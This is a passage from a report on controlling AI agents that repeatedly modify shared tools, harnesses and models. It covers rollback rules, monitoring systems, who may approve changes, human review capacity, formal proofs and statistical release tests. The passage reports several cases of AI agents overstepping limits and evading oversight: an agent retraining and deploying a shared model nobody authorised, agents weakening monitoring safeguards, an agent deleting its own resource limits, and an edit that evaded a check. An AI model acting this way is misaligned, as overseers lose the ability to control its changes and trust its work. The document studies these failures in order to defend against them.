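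Zhang and colleagues isolated this effect by having GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each write two candidate replacements for all 42 faulty programs. Both candidates failed in 14 of the 84 model-program pairs. In all 14, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program in use, while restoring the correct original ended the unsafe behaviour.

Such a fault can persist even after full testing begins. In a follow-up with 198 histories, the loop selected an unsafe program 346 times after that point. Each time, the incumbent and both candidates had failed the tests, and the loop kept the incumbent. Qwen3 Coder accounted for 345 of these selections. A better improver makes this rarer, but the system still needs a rule for what to do when every option fails.

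| Response when no candidate passes | What runs next | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the incumbent | The version that has just failed | The known fault continues |
| Restore the original | The first version | It gives up every later gain and may fail under new rules |
| Validated rollback | An earlier version that passes the current tests | It requires retesting, and perhaps no version will pass |
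| Pause | Nothing | Permitted work stops too |

Validated rollback differs from the common practice of returning to the "last known good" version. In each of the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues identified the latest version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rules, 20 of these versions were unsafe and 15 failed in other ways, so almost half would have been bad choices for a rollback.

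The researchers also tested a rule change that no earlier version, including the original, could satisfy. The improver wrote a valid program within one generation in 23 of 24 histories; in the other, it needed two. Keeping the incumbent there meant one generation of unsafe behaviour, while pausing meant one generation without work.

The pause caused little disruption because the repair came quickly. If 200 agents had to wait days for a repair, a pause would cause much more. A company can try validated rollback first, pause only if no earlier version passes, and limit the pause to actions that the fault affects. A search tool that ranks files poorly can keep running during a repair, but a program that acts on revoked permissions should not.

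### What the safeguards cost

In their main study, Zhang and colleagues measured whether improvement remains worthwhile with these protections. They followed 288 starting programs for 12 generations on four kinds of task: using a session's permissions, writing files inside an allowed folder, using approved tools and acting with a user's consent. The first two methods in the table used only half of the tests until the fourth generation.

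| Method | Fully correct at the end, of 288 | Average service cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they occur | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 288 | 43.5% |
| Full tests from the start | 288 | 43.4% |

Some of the 60.9% saving came from skipping necessary checks, so the drop to about 43% overstates what was given up for safety. Blocking stopped all unauthorised actions, but 35 of the final programs no longer completed all their permitted work.

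The 43% figure is also a high estimate for well-written software, because half of the original programs contained redundant checks. In the archive experiment with refreshed scores, the median saving was 47.9% compared with an original that had redundant checks, but only 16.6% compared with a program that makes one check per request.

These savings exclude the cost of testing. If each new version handled only one batch of work, testing would cost more than the optimisation saved. With 100 batches per version, validated rollback reduced the combined cost of service and testing by 35%, not counting the cost of running the improver. Sharing a component can spread its testing costs over many users.

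The testbed shows how a loop can preserve a fault, but gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice. The programs were small, the tests gave correct verdicts on the cases they covered, and the improvers did not change themselves. Zhang and colleagues also tried existing benchmarks of airline and retail customer service, with mixed results. In cases where a user had withdrawn consent four exchanges earlier, agents proposed an unauthorised change 42 times out of 224 before the improvement process and 40 times out of 224 after it. That trial gives no sign that repeated improvement made unauthorised actions more common.

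### Rolling back a component that other agents use

Each program in the testbed worked alone, but when agents share a component, some may have adapted to the version being withdrawn. Suppose a new release of the company's search tool lets agents filter results by date, and over the next month 60 of the 200 agents receive prompts and skills that use the filter. If a fault then forces a return to the earlier release, those 60 agents will make calls that the tool does not support, even though that release may still pass every test written for it.

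A rollback test should therefore include the current versions of the dependent agents. If the old release breaks some of them, engineers can keep the new interface and restore only the old ranking code behind it. They can also roll back the affected prompts and skills if they know which edits relied on the new release.

Because components interact, removing one can also change performance by a different amount than adding it did. Lin and colleagues took the memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the agent's steps) from their evolved harness and added each separately to the starting harness. The separate gains summed to 11.1 points, but the complete evolved harness gained only 7.3. On the 30 hardest tasks, the starting harness with only the evolved memory added scored 63.3%, while the complete harness scored 53.3% because several of its parts prompted the agent to repeat the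 same checks.

A rollback can restore an earlier version of a program but leave in place the data that the faulty version wrote. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the source code of the assistant software OpenClaw. The system stores conversations, memory, credentials and settings outside the program, so they survive both updates and rollbacks. This protects users' work, but the restored version may be unable to read a new file format or may rely on a false note left by the faulty version. If a permission checker saves its answers in such a store, an earlier version that also reuses saved answers could act on an outdated approval.

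Restoring an old copy of the data would remove the bad records along with all the good work done since. Labeling each record with the version that wrote it allows a more selective cleanup. Engineers can delete saved answers that are easy to recompute and review the rest. If the company discovers a fault after three days, its agents will have completed 6,000 tasks. If one in 20 left a note, the labels reduce the review to 300 notes. If the file format changes, the new version can write files that both versions can read until a rollback is no longer likely.

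### Monitoring and rollback in three systems

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that an agent that edits the harness of later agents needs stronger governance than one that only repairs ordinary code. MOSS, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE) and the Self-Healing Harness all check changes after making them, but look for different kinds of failure.

| System | Check after a change | What counts as failure | What it can miss |
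|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS | Health checks for up to 90 seconds | The program does not pass three checks in a row | Wrong answers from a program that runs normally |
| AHE | All benchmark tasks in the next round | The results contradict the improver's prediction | Faults outside the benchmark |
| Self-Healing Harness | Replays of stored sessions with all active rules | A score falls by 0.05 or more | Small losses spread over many tasks |

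After a user approves an update, MOSS replaces the running program and checks every five seconds that the new version is active and responds to status commands. If the new version does not pass three checks in a row within 90 seconds, a supervisor restores the last version known to work. The supervisor runs outside the program it replaces, so a faulty update cannot easily disable this rollback.

The checks confirm that the program is running but do not test whether it does the right thing, so the program with outdated permissions would pass them. MOSS also scans later conversations for poor work, but it uses the results to plan the next edit, not to trigger a rollback. The version it would roll back to has passed earlier checks, but those results may no longer be very informative after a rule change. Cai and colleagues report that the average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 in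 their case study. The update succeeded, so the study did not test the rollback.

AHE, a system by Lin and colleagues, stores each harness component in its own file. For every edit, the improver predicts which tasks will improve and which may get worse. In the next round, AHE compares these predictions with the results and reverses the edits that did not work, file by file. Over nine rounds, the improver predicted 51% of the tasks that improved but only 11% of those that got worse, which is about twice the rate of random guessing. Each task had only two attempts, so some of the changes were due to chance and could not have been predicted. Even so, a company should not limit its monitoring to the risks that the improver lists.

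AHE also detects a loss only after the edit has been in place for a full round. A round took about three hours, and the company's agents would complete about 250 tasks in that time. The delay did no harm in the experiment because no outside users depended on the harness.

The Self-Healing Harness shows how accepted changes can alter the conditions under which other accepted changes operate. Tayebati and colleagues compared the harness with an unmodified agent on AppWorld tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna. The harness scored 1.7 points higher than the unmodified agent in the first quarter of the run, but 1.6 points lower in the last quarter. Meanwhile, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed its own test, but together they may have conflicted or competed for the model's attention. The harness replayed stored failures to catch such problems, but it checked for large drops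 in single cases, and this decline was small and spread across many cases. With a different model on the same benchmark, the harness stayed ahead throughout, so accumulating rules does not always cause a decline.

When the Self-Healing Harness cannot replay old sessions, it monitors the next three sessions to see whether the original failure becomes less frequent. This method does not check for damage to other work. In four runs on Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the system retired no rules. With monitoring, runs took about 1.7 to 7 times as long as those of the unmodified agent.

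Tayebati and colleagues could see the decline on AppWorld because they had an unmodified agent to compare with. A company with 200 agents can make a similar comparison by leaving 20 of them on the earlier version of a component. Over five days, those 20 would complete 1,000 tasks and the others 9,000. If the two groups do similar work, chance moves the difference in success rates by about 1.5 points, so the company could detect a five-point loss but not a loss of 1.6 points. Cai and colleagues reject partial releases for MOSS because each installation is a single agent tied to its user's data. For a company with many agents, the comparison group also shows how well the earlier version handles current work before anyone needs to roll back to it.

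## Who may authorise a change and what people can review

### A repair that replaced the shared model

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 study from the AI security company Irregular, tested what a maintenance agent does when it has much more access than its task requires. The study used two copies of an open-weights model, which anyone can download and run, both loaded from the same saved file. One copy powered a coding agent, and the other powered an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into kelp, a query language that the researchers had invented, and at the start it got none of the held-out test queries right.

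According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, an agent was told that users kept getting wrong answers. The prompt ended: "Make sure it handles them. You have full shell access." Nobody mentioned training or deployment, but the agent could reach the application's code, local tests, training tools, the model's weights and the path for deploying a new version. It concluded that the model was causing the wrong answers, trained it further and replaced the old version with the result. The new model then powered the application and every future copy of the agent.

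Agents proposed retraining more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code hinted at training. They were less reliable at completing the whole update, and Irregular's summary gives no completion rate. The experiment shows that an ordinary instruction can lead to a new shared model, but not how often this would happen in workplaces. The setup favoured retraining, because the model lacked knowledge of a language and the agent had everything it needed to add it.

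The retraining had side effects. TechRadar reports that the new model could reproduce three of the six invented values Irregular had planted in the training data: an access key, an email address and a home address. In a separate test, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the model. An unrelated chatbot running on it could have revealed the planted address even though nobody had changed the chatbot's code.

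### Permission for each step and permission for the result

Training a model and deploying one can each be a legitimate engineering task, but Irregular points out that combining them can produce lasting changes that nobody separately authorised. The agent had access to each step, but no one had decided that it should replace a model that other services depended on. Its instruction was ambiguous, because "make sure it handles them" could cover any repair. Companies already face this ambiguity. Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that in October 2026 two OpenAI agents interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring safeguards.

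The same gap could arise with the company's code-search tool. Suppose the maintainer is allowed to write to a shared folder, run the tests and restart the search service. Each permission has an everyday use, but together they let the maintainer release a new version to all 200 agents without approval. An auditor who checked the permissions one by one would find nothing wrong, and checking every combination would soon become impractical.

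It is easier to control the effect. Every release reaches the 200 agents through the service that loads the tool. If that service loads only approved versions, it doesn't matter how the maintainer combines its other permissions. Each approval can include a *hash*, a short code computed from the contents of the files. Any later edit changes the hash, so the service refuses the edited files. This works only if the maintainer can't issue approvals or alter the service. With these controls, Irregular's agent could still have trained a new model, but the application would have kept loading the old one.

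An instruction gives weaker protection than a technical limit. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the improver's prompt prohibits changes to tests or evaluation infrastructure, but an improver that misreads the prompt can still edit those files unless something else stops it. In *SelfSearch* (2026), the agent may rewrite its entire code repository, but grading, execution limits and the record of the agent's actions are outside that repository. This is safer because an agent can remove limits that it can edit, as the Self-Taught Optimizer did when it deleted resource limits from its own prompt.

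### Five powers in the loop

A loop that changes shared components involves at least five decisions, and different people or systems can make them.

| Power | Possible holder at the company | Risk if the improver also holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change | The maintainer agent | None beyond the quality of its proposals |
| Edit the tests | A team that owns the tests | It can make a poor candidate pass |
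| Approve a release | A person who answers to the owners of the dependent agents | Nobody else has to agree |
| Widen permissions | The security team | It can give itself the other powers |
| Order a rollback | Any affected team, for its own agents | It can keep its own faulty version in use |

Permissions need the closest control, because an improver that can widen them can remove every other limit. A request for wider access should therefore be separate from the change that needs it. When the maintainer extended code search to configuration files, the agents gained access to passwords, but the change reached the gate as a search improvement. A separate request would have gone to someone responsible for reviewing access.

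Ordering a rollback should be easier than approving a release, because delay can add to the harm. But an earlier version may also be unsafe if the rules have changed since it passed its tests. The company can let any affected team stop using the current version immediately, but require up-to-date test results before anyone chooses the replacement.

Dividing the powers helps only if those who hold them judge independently. SkillClaw had separate steps for writing and judging skills, but in its main experiment the same model did both. Dividing the powers also takes time and staff, and a small team may not be able to fill five roles. It should at least keep the improver away from the tests, the approvals and the permissions.

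### Proposal-only changes in EvoAgent

*EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this division to an assistant for companies that trade abroad. The assistant can improve a user's profile, memory and skills, but it can't change the model, the tool code or the instructions for improvement. Skills have the strictest rule, because agents can read and propose them but never write them.

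A skill change goes through four steps:

1. A reviewing agent reads a finished session and proposes a new skill or an edit to an existing one.
2. The server checks the proposal and stores it. The agent receives only a receipt.
3. The user sees the proposal, including every file that it would write.
4. If the user confirms, the server applies the stored copy.

Because the confirmation refers to the stored copy, an agent cannot show the user one version and install another. The server also rejects an update if the skill has changed since the agent proposed it. It keeps one earlier version of each skill, so the user can undo a change or a deletion, but two bad updates in a row erase the last good version.

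In the first open-source release, only the user interface enforced the confirmation rule, so a program that contacted the server directly could presumably have skipped confirmation. The current release enforces the rule on the server, and 55 automated tests check how it behaves. Zhang and colleagues evaluated an earlier business version of EvoAgent, so they have no evidence of how the rule affects the quality or safety of skills.

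There are still two ways around the rule. The reviewing agent can write to long-term memory without confirmation, so a bad lesson from one session could influence the next. A skill can also name plugins, which the system attaches when it loads the skill. A user who confirms a new skill may therefore also change which tools the agent can use, although a skill cannot add new tool code.

In EvoAgent, the user's confirmation also takes the place of a test, though the user may know a great deal about exports and little about software. AutoRefine, another system that Zhang and colleagues discuss, accepts a new skill only after checks show that it fixes the linked failures without causing regressions. Relying on the user's confirmation is easier to defend for private skills, because the person who approves a change is the one it affects. If 200 agents shared the skills, one user would be deciding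 for everyone else, and the loop would need both a test and an approver who represents the other users.

### What people can read

The best argument for human review of harness changes is that people can read them. Chen and colleagues describe the harness as something outsiders can inspect and edit. In Agentic Harness Engineering, Lin and colleagues also keep a versioned list of every edit, though they call the system a research prototype and say its protection against misuse is incomplete.

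People cannot review model weights in the same way. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes that even a specialist would struggle to tell from a model's weights what it was trained to do. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere claimed that GPT-6 Astra could do this for some small models. In one case, it worked out from the weights that a model had learned to play the video game Pong. These models were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and anyone who relied on such a reading would have to trust the model that produced it.

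An approval means something different when the reviewer cannot read the change. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited some of its 27 billion weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers want a person to approve every model made in this way. That person could check the test results but not read the edit itself, whereas a reviewer can do both with a change to a skill or a tool.

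Reviewers can read a change and still not predict its effects. The edit that let the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 evade its check looked like routine tidying, and AFlow's workflow looked harmless but sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Reviewers are good at spotting an outside address in a script or a deleted test, but much worse at predicting how a model will respond to a new sentence in its instructions.

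### What happened to review when output doubled

Agents can also produce changes faster than people can read them. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output within twelve months. The measure of output was the number of merged *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

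| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times the level of early 2025. AI caused part of the increase, and the researchers' main estimate is that it multiplied output by 1.46. Total pull request volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. If the volume and review figures start from the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

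The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Commented reviews did not keep pace with the volume of pull requests, which is what one would expect if reviewers had run out of time. An approval without comment does not prove carelessness, however, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong.

The merge rate declined slowly, though He et al. describe it as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Neither figure shows that quality held up. A merge rate depends on the reviewers as well as the code. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers reject 40 of them. If 100 of the next 1,000 are faulty and reviewers again reject 40, the merge rate stays the same, but the number of faulty changes merged rises from 10 to 60.

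A revert rate counts only the faults that someone noticed, traced to a change and fixed by undoing it. The ranking rule that hurt 20 agents on an old codebase might never be reverted, because the average looked better. Other faults lead to a new fix instead of a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but the data do not show whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They could not measure defects, outages or how hard the code had become to maintain.

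Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not approve AI-written code without scrutiny. At this company, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than others and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also reports more comments on pull requests from four of the five agents it covers, although agents' pull requests merged faster than people's. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) finds that bot-written pull requests merged at a rate 21.5% below the baseline when GitHub Copilot had reviewed them. People evidently still treat machine-written changes differently, but comments and delays measure reviewers' effort, not how many faults they find.

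All this evidence is about ordinary software. A change to a shared prompt or skill may be shorter than a typical pull request yet affect far more work, so counting changes could understate how much effort it takes to review them properly.

### Choosing which changes people review

Suppose the company's agents propose 40 changes a day to shared components, and a careful review takes 45 minutes. Reviewing every change would take 30 hours a day, the work of nearly four full-time reviewers. Reviewers would catch faults they would miss in a summary, and this approach might suit a loop that changes permissions or monitors. If the number of changes keeps growing, the company must hire more reviewers, slow the agents down or accept shorter reviews. The company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its review.

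When people review by impact, they spend their time on the changes that could do the most harm. If five of the 40 changes affect many agents or involve tests, permissions or monitoring, reviewing those five takes under four hours. Adding a random tenth of the other 35 brings the total to about six and a half hours, which one person can manage. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review and keep track of the code that people no longer read.

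The improver should not decide how important its own changes are. A fixed rule can classify them by the files they touch, the access they need and the number of dependent agents. Even a good rule will misjudge some changes, because a one-line edit to a ranking rule can matter more than a long rewrite of its documentation. Several small changes can also cause harm together, as the accumulating rules in the Self-Healing Harness may have done. The random sample gives the company a chance to find such cases and correct the classification rule.

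*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes using samples to test people's understanding as well. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask those responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain an important part, work on it and any release that depended on it would stop until someone could. Repeated failures would lead to rollback of the affected releases. The proposal responds to a change in how some researchers say they work. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

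Sampling is an efficient way to find a widespread problem. If 10% of a team's work is not understood by anyone, an audit of 20 random pieces has an 88% chance of including at least one such piece. But sampling offers little protection against a single dangerous edit, which would probably fall outside the sample.

Models can review every change at a cost that people cannot match. The weakness is that a reviewing model may miss the same faults as the model that wrote the change, or as another reviewer. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fraction *m* of faults, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. The share of faults that both miss is

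m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty changes and their errors are independent, both will miss the same change 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 12%. For two copies of a model that always make the same mistakes, it is the full 20%. Using models from different developers may lower the correlation, but models that learned from similar text could still share blind spots. A reviewing model might also follow a misleading instruction in a skill instead of reporting it.

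He and colleagues did not measure this correlation, and they note that research on automated reviewers is only beginning. A company could estimate it by planting known faults in test changes and recording which reviewers miss each one. Some of the faults should come from people and some from the model that normally writes the changes. Bodkin and colleagues discuss other researchers' related idea of *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its usual oversight detects the sabotage. Until a company has such results, it can use model review to filter all changes, but it has little basis for letting it replace human reviewers on the most consequential ones.

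### What developers' safety frameworks cover between releases

Anthropic and OpenAI both have frameworks for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Each company can change the prompts, tools and control code that its internal agents use between model releases. Such changes can matter as much as a new model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's evolved harness roughly tripled the share of SWE-bench tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved, with no change to the model itself. An assessment using the original harness would have greatly underestimated the later system.

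Bodkin and colleagues found that existing proposals for pausing development or adding safeguards, including Anthropic's, mostly depend on technical results such as tests for dangerous capabilities or evidence of misalignment. Under such a rule, a harness edit triggers a pause or safeguards only if someone tests the changed agent and its results cross a threshold. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model to the public leave a wider gap, because they do not cover systems used only by the company's own staff.

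Both companies publish measurements of how much research their agents do, but Bodkin and colleagues report that neither has proposed a level at which these figures would trigger limits. Both also hold certificates for model development under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Auditors check that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand a particular change.

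OpenAI has one control that applies between releases. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the company requires Auto-Review, an automated check, for all internal use of its Codex coding agents. After the October incidents, it updated the check to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of agent work, and to shut down any work that does not meet this requirement. These controls could stop a harness edit that removes a monitor, but they are less suited to stopping one that leaves monitoring intact and makes every agent slightly worse at one kind of task.

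The closest published description for Anthropic concerns working practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and has described the steps by which companies adopt AI. He places Anthropic at a step where automatic reviews and controls on what agents receive act as guardrails, and people step in only for exceptions. He says the company is moving towards a step where Claude starts most of the agents itself.

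OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, argues that laboratories should have to track and publicly report indicators of recursive self-improvement. Outsiders could learn from these reports how quickly agents are taking over research, but not who may approve changes to the tools those agents share.

None of this establishes that either framework requires a new assessment, or a named person's approval, when a company changes an internal harness between releases. If a company updates its tools every night and assesses its agents every three months, about 90 versions go into use between assessments. A framework could address these accumulated changes by requiring an early assessment whenever the agents' score on a fixed capability test has moved by a set amount since the last assessment, or whenever a change affects permissions, evaluators or monitoring.

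## What evidence would justify trusting such a loop

A developer who lets agents update shared components without approving every change is predicting that future changes will do more good than harm. A mathematical proof would be the strongest support for that prediction, and one early design for a self-improving program required such a proof.

### What a Gödel machine has to prove

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, is a program with two parts. One does the machine's work, and the other searches for proofs. The search starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, its environment and the reward it should maximise. The machine may rewrite any of its code, including the proof searcher, but only once it has proved that

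U(switch to the new program now) > U(keep the current program)

where U is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its run. Keeping the current program includes continuing to search for other rewrites. The machine must therefore prove that making this change now is better than waiting for another one, which can be harder than proving that the new program beats the old.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the axioms. To apply the rule to the code-search tool, the company would need axioms that describe what its developers will ask next month and how 200 language-model agents will respond to a different list of passages, and nobody knows how to write those. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that any consistent system of axioms that a machine can work through, and that covers ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine may therefore pass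 over a useful rewrite because no proof of its value exists. It may also pass over one because the proof would take longer to find than the rewrite is worth.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor's proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, studied agents that build successors much like themselves, in a pattern that repeats like tiles. Suppose a parent agent acts only after proving, in a formal theory T, that the action serves its goal. It is considering a successor that would follow the same rule with the same theory. The difficulty then arises in four steps:

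1. The parent cannot list everything the successor will do, so it needs a general reason to approve it.
2. The natural reason is that the successor will act only on proofs in T, and whatever T proves is true.
3. To use this reason, the parent must prove within T, for every relevant statement φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true.
4. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules this out for any φ that T does not already prove.

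In symbols, with □φ for "T proves φ" and ⊢ for "proves", the theorem is

if T ⊢ (□φ → φ), then T ⊢ φ

A theory that proved that everything it proves is true would prove every statement, including "deleting the codebase serves the goal", so a consistent theory cannot give the parent the reason it needs.

The parent can avoid the problem by building a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve one that uses T₉, but after ten generations the series has no weaker theory left. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, though they say these only partly address the underlying problem. They call their extension to probabilistic environments very crude, which is a limitation because agents that edit software always work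 under uncertainty. A Gödel machine faces the same obstacle when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites that the new version will choose by proof.

Despite the theorem, people can trust a loop on other grounds. A company can put a small proof checker outside the loop, with axioms that no agent can change, and require every version of the improver to submit a proof with each change. No version then has to rely on its successor's reasoning. The company still has to trust the checker, but it can base that trust on short, readable code and a long record of use.

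### What a developer can prove about a permission check

Proof becomes practical when a component is small and has an exact requirement. One example is the shortcut from the rule-change experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a program saves the permission service's answer and reuses it while the token's version number stays the same. The requirement is that the program never performs a protected action that the service would forbid at that moment.

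The proof depends on one statement: if the token's current number equals the saved number, the saved answer is still correct. A developer shows that every possible event keeps this statement true.

- When the program asks the service, it saves the answer and the number together, so the statement is true immediately afterwards.
- When someone changes the token's permission, the number changes too. The two numbers no longer match, and the program has to ask again.
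- No other event affects the permission or either number.

The statement therefore holds after any sequence of events, provided that no permission can change between the check and the action. A test suite, by contrast, checks only the sequences written into it.

With delegated permission, the proof fails at its claim about "no other event", because revoking an earlier grant changes the permission without changing the number. The proof also fails for the program that saved one number for several requests, although that program passed the updated tests. Zhang and colleagues use "certificate" for a recorded pass on a test suite and state that it is not a formal proof, and these two faults show how much that difference can matter.

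A proof applies only to a written model of the rules, so someone must notice when the real rules change and run the proof again. It also doesn't show that the rules are sensible. If the company has given its agents access to configuration files that contain passwords, a verified program will let them read the passwords. A program that refuses every request also meets the safety requirement, so the developer needs a second proof, or a test, that permitted work gets done.

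In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that improvement loops rely on, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They find that loops with higher-ranked signals have shown stronger improvement. But most shared components have no exact requirement to prove, because nobody can write down what makes a search ranking or a paragraph of advice correct in every case. Trust in a loop that edits such components therefore has to come from tests.

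### Five claims that tests can refute

For these components, a developer has to support five claims. A test supports a claim only if the developer has said in advance which result would refute it. The limits in this table are examples for the company with 200 agents.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The gate misses at most 1% of harmful changes | Outsiders hide 300 known faults among ordinary candidates | The gate accepts seven or more |
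| A change gains at least three points on unseen work | A separate team runs both versions once on new tasks | The whole 95% confidence interval is below three points |
| No group of dependent agents loses more than one point | Some tasks, chosen at random, use the new version while the rest use the old | In some group, the whole interval shows a larger loss |
| Monitors detect a serious fault within 100 tasks | Engineers release a known fault in an isolated copy of the system | More than 100 tasks finish before an alert |
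| Rollback reaches every agent within ten minutes and restores a working version | The company holds an unannounced drill | An agent still loads the withdrawn version, or the restored one fails current tests |

Many results will neither support nor refute the claim. If the measured gain is four points with an interval from one to seven, the data fit the three-point claim but also a smaller gain. For a release that reaches every agent, the company should then treat the claim as unsupported and collect more evidence. Even a gate with a statistical guarantee, such as the Two-Gate rule of Cai and colleagues, needs this kind of outside check, because the guarantee depends on the test tasks resembling real work.

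### Planted faults

Suppose the gate rejects all 300 planted faults. If its true miss rate is p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

If the gate catches all 300 planted faults, the company can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. One miss would raise that bound to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 planted faults with no misses. The company must also submit changes it knows are good, since a gate that rejects everything would catch all 300 faults.

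The 1% figure applies only to faults like the ones planted. Suppose the 300 faults are 30 variations on each of ten types, and the gate catches either every variation of a type or none. The test then contains about ten independent observations instead of 300. With no misses in ten, the upper bound on the share of fault types that the gate misses is 26%.

The calculation leaves out faults of an entirely new type. If one real fault in ten is of a type that nobody planted, and the gate misses half of those, its overall miss rate is at least 5%, whatever the test showed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access.

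A good set of planted faults includes past incidents, faults written by people, and faults written by the improver's own model. People outside the improvement team should plant them, and the company should keep some types of fault secret. If the improver learns all the types, it may produce changes that avoid the known patterns but fail in other ways.

### Staged releases with a comparison group

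Some harm will appear only in real work. In a staged release, part of the work moves to the new version while a comparison group stays on the old one. Suppose the company's agents share a file-editing tool that works correctly in 99% of tasks, and a new version lowers this to 98%. For two groups of equal size, the number of tasks that each group needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

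where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that two equally good versions would appear to differ one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, the chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The result is

7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300 tasks per group

If half of the 200 agents receive the new version, each group completes 1,000 tasks a day and the test takes a little over two days. If only 20 agents receive it, the test takes about eight days, but the new version handles about 1,600 tasks instead of 2,300, so a one-point drop causes 16 extra failures instead of 23. Either test has a one-in-five chance of missing a drop of this size.

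The number of tasks needed depends on the starting rate and the size of the drop. Results near 99% vary little, so a small drop is fairly easy to detect. Detecting a one-point drop from 70% to 69% would take about 33,000 tasks per group. Detecting a drop from 99% to 94% would take only about 210 per group, or five hours of work with half the agents in each group.

The formula assumes that tasks are independent. If the company assigns whole agents to each version, tasks done by the same agent will tend to succeed or fail together, because some agents will have harder work than others. With 100 agents in each group and a correlation of only 0.02 between such tasks, the requirement rises from 2,300 tasks to about 4,200. Assigning individual tasks at random removes most of this problem. It works less well if agents keep notes, because a note written under the new version can affect a later task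 under the old one.

A trial can also miss a real loss. One with 100 tasks will rarely detect a drop of one percentage point in the success rate, so finding no loss proves little. The company should instead require the confidence interval to rule out any loss larger than the one it has agreed to tolerate. If the true success rate of both versions is 99%, about 1,550 tasks per group give an 80% chance of ruling out a one-point loss.

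These figures limit how fast a trustworthy loop can run. The 20 agents on the old codebase complete 200 tasks a day, so detecting a one-point drop in that group alone would take a 23-day trial. A loop that changes the tool every night cannot wait that long for each trial to finish. The company can screen nightly updates for large losses within hours, then combine several weeks of updates into one release for the longer trial. If it can do neither, it has no basis for claiming that small groups are safe.

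### Whether detection and rollback come in time

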